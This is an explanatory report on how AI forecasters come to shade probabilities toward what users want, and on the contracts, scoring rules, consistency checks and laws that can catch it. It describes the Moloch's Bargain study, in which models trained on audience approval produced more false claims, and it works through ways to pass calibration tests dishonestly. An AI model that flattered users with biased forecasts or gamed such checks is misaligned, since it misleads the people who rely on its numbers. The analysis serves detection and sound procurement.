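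Geolitica's website quoted a Plainfield sergeant who praised the software for predicting a robbery that took place ten feet away. With 80 predictions a day, a few impressive successes are almost inevitable, and a vendor can advertise only those. But the anecdote doesn't show that Geolitica adjusted its predictions to please the police, and the Plainfield police don't seem to have been very pleased. Captain David Guarino said the department had hoped the software would make it more effective but hardly used it and eventually dropped it. In Elgin, Illinois, many officers thought they could make similar predictions themselves, and the department stopped using the software, so telling customers what they already knew did not keep them in that case.

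The market did eventually correct itself. Geolitica planned to close at the end of 2023, and the company that hired its engineers said it had not wanted the prediction code. But The Markup published its check of the predictions almost five years after they were made, and only one of the 38 police departments it had asked could provide enough patrol records.

### Training models to win over an audience

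El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested whether competing for approval makes language models less truthful. They trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, to write sales pitches for products, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news stories. A model wrote two versions of each message, and 20 simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini, chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning messages. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o checked the messages for false claims, and the table gives the percentage it flagged.

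| Task and model | Before training | Trained on winners | Trained on winners and comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% | 5.5% |

False claims became more common in five of the six cases, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. Some were small inventions, such as calling a watch case silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone, or reporting 80 deaths in a bombing instead of 78. The largest increase was in Qwen's social media posts, which the paper reports as 188.6% more disinformation, but this amounts to about three more false posts in every hundred. Llama's posts became more truthful.

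The link between winning and lying is also weaker than the paper suggests. Its abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from Llama models trained with different methods. When Qwen was trained on winning pitches, its false sales claims rose by about half, yet its pitches won only 50.1% of contests against the untrained model.

El and Zou also showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who chose the one from the trained Llama model in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%. Training on simulated customers can therefore produce text that real people prefer. But after training, only about 0.3% more of the model's pitches contained false claims. That increase is far too small to explain the preference, so most of the extra appeal must have come from something else, such as better writing.

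Results were weaker with a second simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales claims still increased by 18% on average, but election disinformation did not increase on average, and social media disinformation increased by only 9%.

Unlike real customers, the simulated customers in this experiment couldn't return a product, read a bad review or remember who had misled them. El and Zou accept that real users might punish false claims because they know things that the simulated ones didn't. None of the tasks involved a forecast. The experiment makes it more plausible that choosing messages by approval can reduce accuracy somewhat, but it doesn't support any particular estimate of how much this would bias probabilities.

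### Customers who lose money when forecasts are wrong

Traders and insurers have strong reasons to want accurate forecasts. Suppose a prediction market contract costs 20 cents and pays $1 if an event happens. A forecaster puts the chance at 25%, but it is really 15%. A trader who believes the forecast and buys the contract loses five cents on average. An insurer that thinks a risk is 1% when it is really 2% may charge half of what it will pay out in claims.

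Some of these customers build their own forecasters, so no outside vendor has to please them. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater that searches the news, reconciles several forecasts of the same event and then statistically corrects the result for known biases in language models. A firm that wanted only flattering forecasts would have little reason to add that correction.

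Traders can also find errors faster than most customers. A trader whose AI bets on hundreds of short-term markets a week could collect 500 outcomes within about a month. Astral Codex Ten reports that one founder's system turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, and that another company said its forecasts were beating the stock market by 25%. Founders whose systems lost money are less likely to talk about it, so these stories don't show how well the typical product does, and profit doesn't measure calibration in any case.

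Other customers could check a forecaster fairly cheaply. At $8 a forecast, testing it on 500 questions that will settle soon would cost $4,000. A buyer can check even more quickly against market prices, by asking why a system forecasts 40% when the market price implies 15%. But a buyer who rejects systems that disagree with the market will favour those that copy it.

These checks are less likely in a large company, where a manager may use a forecast to win a budget and move to another job before the outcome is known.

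### What AI forecasting companies publish

Several companies were selling AI forecasts in 2026, including FutureSearch, Preseen and Lightning Rod Labs. Mantic launched in 2025 to forecast disruptions for businesses and governments, according to UKTN's *AI startup that ‘predicts’ world events emerges from stealth with £3m* (2025). Tech.eu's *Mantic which claims to forecast global events emerges from stealth* (2025) lists the trading firm DRW among its investors.

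Lightning Rod Labs publishes calibration as well as accuracy figures. Its *Foresight V1 32B* describes a model trained on actual outcomes instead of approval. *Foresight-32B beats frontier LLMs on live Polymarket predictions* explains that the company tested the model on unsettled questions to avoid leaked answers. On 251 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, the company reports a Brier score of 0.199 and an expected calibration error of 6.0 percentage points for Foresight-32B, compared with 0.205 and 7.8 points for OpenAI's o3.

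These are good figures, but 251 questions are too few to show much about calibration. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster's answers fell into ten groups of 25, with average probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, luck alone would produce an average gap of about six points between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies. So the model may be almost perfectly calibrated, or it may add several points to every forecast. A test of this size has an 80% chance of detecting a constant bias only if the bias is about eight points or more.

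A smaller model, *Cournot Cold 4B*, is documented in more detail than most. Its makers committed in writing to a cut-off date, scored it on 277 questions that settled afterwards, and reported miscalibration of 0.0034 and resolution of 0.067. Judging by Siegert's simulations, most or all of that miscalibration could be noise.

Newer products come with similar tests. Lightning Rod Labs' *Foresight V4* reports Brier scores and calibration errors on widely traded Polymarket questions that settled in early 2026. The company gave every model the same questions and background information, which is a fair way to compare accuracy. Like the public benchmarks, though, the test doesn't include customers who want a particular answer.

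## Which contracts, tests and rules keep a forecaster calibrated?

The best safeguard is to pay a forecaster by a proper scoring rule, on many questions that settle soon, and to make sure the forecaster earns nothing extra for a welcome answer. A calibration test is much weaker, because a forecaster can pass one by mislabelling events, or even without knowing anything about them. Before anyone knows the outcomes, one can check whether related probabilities are consistent, but consistent forecasts can still be biased. Neither US federal purchasing rules nor the accuracy article of the EU's AI Act requires calibration.

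### Paying by the Brier score

Suppose a buyer pays a vendor $300 per forecast, minus $1,000 times the squared error. A forecast of 20% then earns the vendor $260 if the event doesn't happen and costs it $340 if it does. If the vendor believes the probability is 20%, it expects to earn $140 from that forecast, more than from any other. Publishing 35% instead would lower its expected earnings by $22.50.

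The payment also rewards resolution. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.134 would earn $76 more per forecast than one who scored 0.21 by always quoting the base rate. But if the extra skill requires more than $76 of research per forecast, the vendor will make more money by quoting the base rate.

The contract fails when the vendor can earn more elsewhere by biasing its forecasts. If each percentage point added to a forecast brings in $3 of other business, the vendor profits most by adding 15 points, which gains it $45 and loses it an average of $22.50 under the contract. The buyer could cut the most profitable bias to one point by raising the $1,000 stake to $15,000. But the vendor would then be paid $9,000 less for a single forecast of 20% if the event happened than if it didn't. A vendor that dislikes risk could shrink this gap by biasing its forecasts towards 50% instead, because the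 squared error at 50% is the same either way. Spreading the payment over hundreds of independent forecasts reduces the risk, because most of the luck averages out.

A single large project doesn't allow such averaging. One consultancy stood to receive $12 million in contracts if investors bought the bonds for a toll road whose traffic it had forecast. Suppose such a firm believes a road has a 40% chance of covering its debts. Publishing 80% instead would raise the chance of a sale by ten percentage points, worth $1.2 million to the firm, and add 0.4² = 0.16 to its expected squared error. The contract would have to charge more than $7.5 million per unit of squared error to make the honest forecast more profitable. It would be simpler to bar the forecaster from the later contracts, much as the 2003 settlement stopped American banks from funding research with underwriting income.

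The contract is also weaker when outcomes take years to be known. If the vendor discounts later penalties by 10% a year, a ten-year wait raises the most profitable bias in its forecasts from 15 points to 39. The buyer can withhold payment until the outcome is known and add interest, but that won't influence an employee who expects to have left by then.

Each vendor's pay should depend only on its own score. A bonus for the most accurate vendor is a poor substitute, because a vendor can improve its odds of coming first by exaggerating its forecasts.

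A contract that pays for accuracy gives the company behind an AI forecaster a reason to train the model on outcomes and to check whether its forecasts lean towards what users hope will happen. A company that earns far more from subscriptions than from accuracy payments may still train the model for users' approval.

### Passing a calibration test dishonestly

Suppose a provider has given 80 events a 20% chance, and only four happened. If its forecasts were calibrated, about 16 would have happened. The provider then gives a 20% chance to 15 more events that are almost certain to happen, such as a supermarket opening as usual tomorrow. When all 15 happen, 19 of the 95 events it gave a 20% chance have happened, which is exactly 20%.

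Each false label adds (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 to the provider's total squared error, while an honest forecast of nearly 100% would have added almost nothing. The table compares three ways of forecasting the same 95 events.

| Published forecasts | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% for the 80 events, 100% for the 15 | 0 | 0.040 |
| 20% for the 80 events, 100% for the 15 | 12.6 points | 0.059 |
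| 20% for all 95 events | 0 | 0.160 |

Forecasting 20% for everything does as well on the calibration test as the honest forecasts in the first row, but its Brier score is four times as bad because it doesn't separate the supermarkets from the rest. A buyer can prevent this trick by choosing the questions, or by testing each subject separately so that forecasts about supermarkets can't offset miscalibrated forecasts about rain.

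A vendor can also mislead a client profitably without filler questions. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (2024) shows how to work out the most profitable strategy for a forecaster that has its own interests but must pass a calibration test. In an invented example, a vendor assesses 100 projects for a client who approves any project with at least a 50% chance of success. Forty of the projects have an 80% chance and sixty have a 20% chance. Honest forecasts would lead to 40 approvals. The vendor instead gives a 50% chance to all 40 good projects and 40 of the poor ones. About half of these 80 projects will succeed (32 good ones and eight poor ones), so the forecasts are calibrated, and the client approves twice as many projects.

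If each success gains the client as much as each failure loses, the client only breaks even, whereas it would have profited from the honest forecasts. The average Brier score worsens from 0.16 to 0.232, which would cost the vendor $7,200 over the 100 forecasts under the $1,000 contract. The deception would still be profitable if each of the 40 extra approvals earned the vendor more than $180.

### Calibrated without knowing anything

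Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can get arbitrarily close to calibrated, even if an opponent chooses each day's weather to make the forecaster look bad. Always forecasting the long-run average would usually work too, but it fails if the climate changes.

The forecaster must be allowed to randomise. Otherwise the opponent could make it rain whenever the forecast was below 50% and keep it dry the rest of the time, so every forecast would be at least 50 points off. Gupta and Ramdas (2022) explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* that the opponent is usually assumed to see everything the forecaster does except its random choices.

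In a simple version of the method, the forecaster keeps a tally for every probability it has used. Suppose rain has been too common after forecasts of 40% and too rare after forecasts of 41%. The forecaster then picks one of the two at random, with the odds set so that neither rain nor sunshine is likely to make its record much worse. It needs a long record and has to learn each outcome soon after the forecast. Under Foster and Vohra's original guarantee, halving the average error takes eight times as many forecasts.

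Passing a calibration test is therefore not evidence that a forecaster knows anything about the subject. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* shows that a forecaster who knows the calibration tests in advance can pass all of them, even if there are infinitely many. However, if the tests include every one that a computer could run, no computer could carry out the forecaster's method. Buyers are less vulnerable to this problem if they score forecasts for resolution as well as calibration, because a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can't reliably tell wet days from dry ones.

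### Measures that don't reward misreporting

Even a knowledgeable forecaster can sometimes look better calibrated by misreporting probabilities. Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues began the systematic study of this problem in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (2024). They call a measure *truthful* if a forecaster gets the best expected result, or close to it, by reporting honest probabilities.

One of their examples repeats a three-day pattern. The first day is a coin toss between rain and sun, the second is always dry and the third is always wet. An honest forecaster puts the chance of rain at 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 100 repetitions, the number of wet first days typically differs from 50 by about four, which counts as miscalibration although it is only luck. A strategic forecaster also says 50% on the first day, then says 50% again on the dry second day if the first was wet, or on the wet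 third day if the first was dry. It then rains on exactly half of the days with a 50% forecast, so the measured calibration error is zero. The Brier score doubles, from 0.083 to 0.167.

Haghtalab and colleagues found that all the common calibration measures reward forecasters for making false forecasts to cancel out errors. The Brier score doesn't, but it isn't a measure of calibration, since someone who correctly gives every fair coin toss a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated and still scores 0.25 instead of 0. Their solution is to give each forecast a 50% chance of being included in the calculation. A forecaster then can't be sure that a false forecast and the error it was meant to cancel will both count. With this measure, the expected error of honest forecasts is within a fixed multiple of the lowest possible, so there may still be a small reward for misreporting.

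Hartline, Hu and Wu (2025), in *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure*, removed that reward for forecasts judged together as one batch. They first showed that an honest forecaster can have a large error under the usual measure. Suppose the true chances vary between one-third and two-thirds and are all slightly different. Each honest forecast then forms its own group, and its error is the gap between the probability and the outcome, which averages about 48 points. A forecaster who says 50% every time has an error close to zero.

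Their measure, called ATB, picks a dividing line q at random between 0 and 1 and splits the forecasts into those below q and the rest. With r for a forecast, y for its outcome (1 or 0) and T for the number of forecasts,

ATB = average over q of [(sum of r − y below q)² + (sum of r − y for the rest)²] / T².

The expected value has two parts. One depends only on the true probabilities, so the forecaster can't change it. The other is never negative and is zero for honest forecasts, so misreporting can't improve the expected value.

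But misreporting doesn't always worsen the result either. ATB is 0, 0.016 and 0 for the three sets of forecasts in the table above, so it doesn't detect the provider who labels everything 20%. That provider could see all 95 questions and count out exactly enough near-certain events. The result changes if the buyer draws 95 questions at random from a large pool with the same mix, and the provider has to say 20% without knowing how many near-certain events will come up. The provider's expected ATB is then about 0.0017, compared with 0.0004 for honest forecasts.

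*Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures* (2025) found that U-calibration, a measure based on how useful forecasts are for decisions, gives forecasters a reason to exaggerate their uncertainty.

Gokul, Hartline and colleagues (2026) proved in *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* that, when outcomes arrive one at a time, no measure can be exactly truthful if it reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasters over long records. Suppose rain is a coin toss for ten days and then certain for the next ten. There is a 1 in 1,024 chance that the first ten days are all dry. An honest forecaster would then have ten forecasts of 50% with no rain, and would look badly miscalibrated. The forecaster could appear perfectly calibrated by still saying 50% on the next ten days, despite knowing that rain is certain, because it would then have rained on ten of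 the 20 days.

Such histories are rare, so the average gain from planning for them can be very small. Gokul and colleagues constructed measures that subtract an allowance for luck and then add a small amount of squared error, as in the Brier score. Under these measures, the possible gain, as a proportion of the forecaster's error, shrinks almost exponentially as the record grows.

These measures serve a buyer better than the usual ones for reporting calibration, but they don't replace payment by the Brier score. They remove the incentive to misreport in order to look calibrated, but a vendor that makes money from forecasts people want to hear still has that reason to distort them.

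### Probabilities that contradict each other

A buyer can find some errors without waiting for outcomes. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) uses the example of a model that gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. Any win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%, so at least one of the forecasts is wrong. The paper reports that such contradictions are the norm, because people usually ask a language model each question separately. It recommends comparing the evidence and reasoning behind the two forecasts, since lowering the second to 40% might change the wrong one.

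*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) describes ten automatic checks for contradictions between a model's forecasts. The checks measure a contradiction by how much a bettor could make from it without risk. For example, if a model gives both main American parties a 60% chance of winning the presidency, a bettor could sell a contract on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The bettor would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

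OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, was asked pairs of questions, one on whether an event would happen and the other on whether it wouldn't. In more than half of the pairs, its forecasts were at least as inconsistent as answers of 50% and 60%.

Consistency also helped predict accuracy, but some checks were much more informative than others. The most useful check compared the chance of two events both happening with the chance of the first multiplied by the chance of the second given the first. Across models, failures on this check had a correlation with the Brier score of 0.92 on questions from forecasting platforms and 0.71 on questions made from news articles. For the simple check on an event and its opposite, the correlations were 0.60 and −0.36, so on the news questions the more consistent models tended to be less accurate.

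Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested 15 models on forecasts of the next day's stock returns. One model gave a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.3% chance of a small rise and an 81.7% chance of one or the other, although the first two add up to 78.3%. The average riskless profit from betting against such inconsistencies ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar staked for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2, while the models' Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by consistency and accuracy had a correlation of 0.91. Some of that correlation could come from training data that included the outcomes, since a model that had memorized them would be both accurate and consistent.

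A consistent forecaster can still be badly wrong. Andrews and Sarkar point out that someone who is certain every share will rise by exactly 150% never contradicts themselves. A model that always answers 50% would pass seven of Paleka and colleagues' ten consistency checks, though it would fail the one that best predicted accuracy. They also found that adjusting a model's answers to fit together made them more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks. According to *Revealed Rationality* (2026), training can also make a model's probabilities more coherent, but a model trained to pass a few known checks could learn to pass them without forecasting any better.

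The usual checks also miss a bias towards what the user wants to hear. Suppose the true chance of an event is 40%. A model tells a user who hopes for the event that it has a 46% chance of happening and a 54% chance of not happening, and tells a user who fears it 36% and 64%. Each pair adds up to 100%, so each user's numbers are consistent. To find the bias, the buyer has to ask the same question for users who want different outcomes. Andrews and Sarkar ran a similar test with details that had no bearing on the shares, and found that these details could make forecasts about ten times as inconsistent.

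### Logs, scorers and corrections

To score a forecaster fairly, someone has to record every forecast before the event and keep the record where the forecaster can't edit it. For an AI forecaster, the record should include the model version and everything the user told the model, because either can change the forecast. Without good records, checking the forecasts may be impossible. When The Markup asked police departments about Geolitica's crime predictions, it found only one with records good enough to check them.

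The log also has to be complete. A vendor that secretly registers all 1,024 possible sets of answers to ten yes-or-no questions will have one perfect record and can hide the rest. An independent scorer should know how many records each vendor has opened. The scorer also shouldn't depend on vendors for money. Standard & Poor's gave higher bond ratings after it began charging the companies it rated, and a scorer paid by forecasters would have the same incentive to be generous.

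Another remedy is to publish the raw probability beside the displayed one. If a weather service's forecasters believe 5% and its app shows 20%, readers can see the difference, and the scorer can later work out which number was better. Publishing both would also have helped to show how much of The Weather Channel's wet bias came from its editing software. A gap between the numbers doesn't prove shading, because it may come from a statistical correction that makes the forecast more accurate. Even when the numbers match, both may be biased if approval training has already made an AI model favour the forecasts its users like.

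Users who know about a bias can try to correct it themselves. If the event happened after only four of 80 forecasts of 20%, they could read "20%" as 5%, although with so few events the true figure could be between about 1% and 12%. The larger danger is that the provider changes its method. If it starts publishing honest forecasts, a market trader who can pay 1 to cover a stall or risk losing 10 to rain may still read 20% as 5% and leave the stall uncovered. Over 100 such days, the trader would lose 200 on average, while covering the stall every day would cost 100.

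A forecaster's bias can change without anyone announcing it. The Weather Channel's next-day wet bias in the warm season had almost disappeared by 2008–10, so a reader who kept subtracting the earlier 6.4 points would have ended up 5.8 points too low. AI companies replace their models much more often, so a correction may be out of date before the user has enough outcomes to estimate it.

### What the law requires

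American consumer law can punish false claims about an AI product's accuracy. In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a proposed order against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting text written by AI. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing found 53% accuracy on general-purpose content (Data Privacy and Security Insider, *Workado Settles with FTC over Alleged Misrepresentations of AI Accuracy*, 2025). The FTC finalized the order on 28 August 2025 (Frankfurt Kurnit, *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*). Workado must now have and keep "competent and reliable evidence" for any claim about how well its detection products work. It must also report on its compliance after one year and then annually for three more.

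The order binds only Workado, but other companies can expect similar treatment if they invent accuracy figures. It is less clear what evidence would satisfy the FTC. Crowell & Moring's *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) says the standards are still developing and will probably involve information about how a company tested and trained its model.

A true accuracy claim can also hide poor calibration. The provider that gave 80 events a 20% chance implied that each probably wouldn't happen, and 76 didn't. It could truthfully advertise 95% accuracy even though its probabilities were four times too high. A company that publishes shaded forecasts and makes no claim about their accuracy would not break an order like Workado's.

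The EU's AI Act will require makers of "high-risk" AI systems to state the systems' accuracy, and the measures they used, in the instructions, as the European Commission's *Article 15* explains. High-risk uses include decisions about credit, insurance and jobs. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that a regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Article 15 doesn't specify which measure of accuracy a company must use. A European standard on the subject is still in preparation, according to a non-binding guide from the Spanish agency AESIA (2025). Unless the standard requires a measure of calibration, a lender's software supplier might state what share of borrowers its system classified correctly without stating whether about 5% of the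 borrowers given a 5% risk of default actually default.

American federal agencies have had to follow two sets of instructions from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) when they buy AI. The newer set, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), covers language models. Contracts must require them to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". A model could meet that requirement and still be miscalibrated, for example by saying 20% when it should say 5%. Agencies may ask vendors for test results on honesty and accuracy, but they don't have to. Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, criticises the policy for letting vendors evaluate themselves.

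The earlier instructions, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), come closer to what a buyer of forecasts needs. They apply to contracts that agencies have put out to tender since the end of September 2025, except those for national security systems. Contracts must let the agency monitor the system's performance regularly, for example every quarter. When an agency runs its own evaluation, it must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not be able to access. OMB also encourages agencies to pay for performance. But an agency may let the vendor do the testing, and the instructions don't mention calibration or proper scoring rules.

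An agency could still use OMB's guidance to write a good forecasting contract. It could choose a few hundred questions that will settle within months, log the vendor's forecasts, have someone independent score them, and pay the vendor according to its Brier score. The vendor couldn't see the outcomes in advance because nobody would know them yet. OMB also wants test data to resemble real use as closely as possible. That is a good reason to include questions from officials who reveal what they hope to hear, and to compare the forecasts they get with those given to officials who hope for the opposite.

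Other agencies might not hear about such a contract. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that the agencies it reviewed were not yet systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases, such as which testing requirements to put in a contract.
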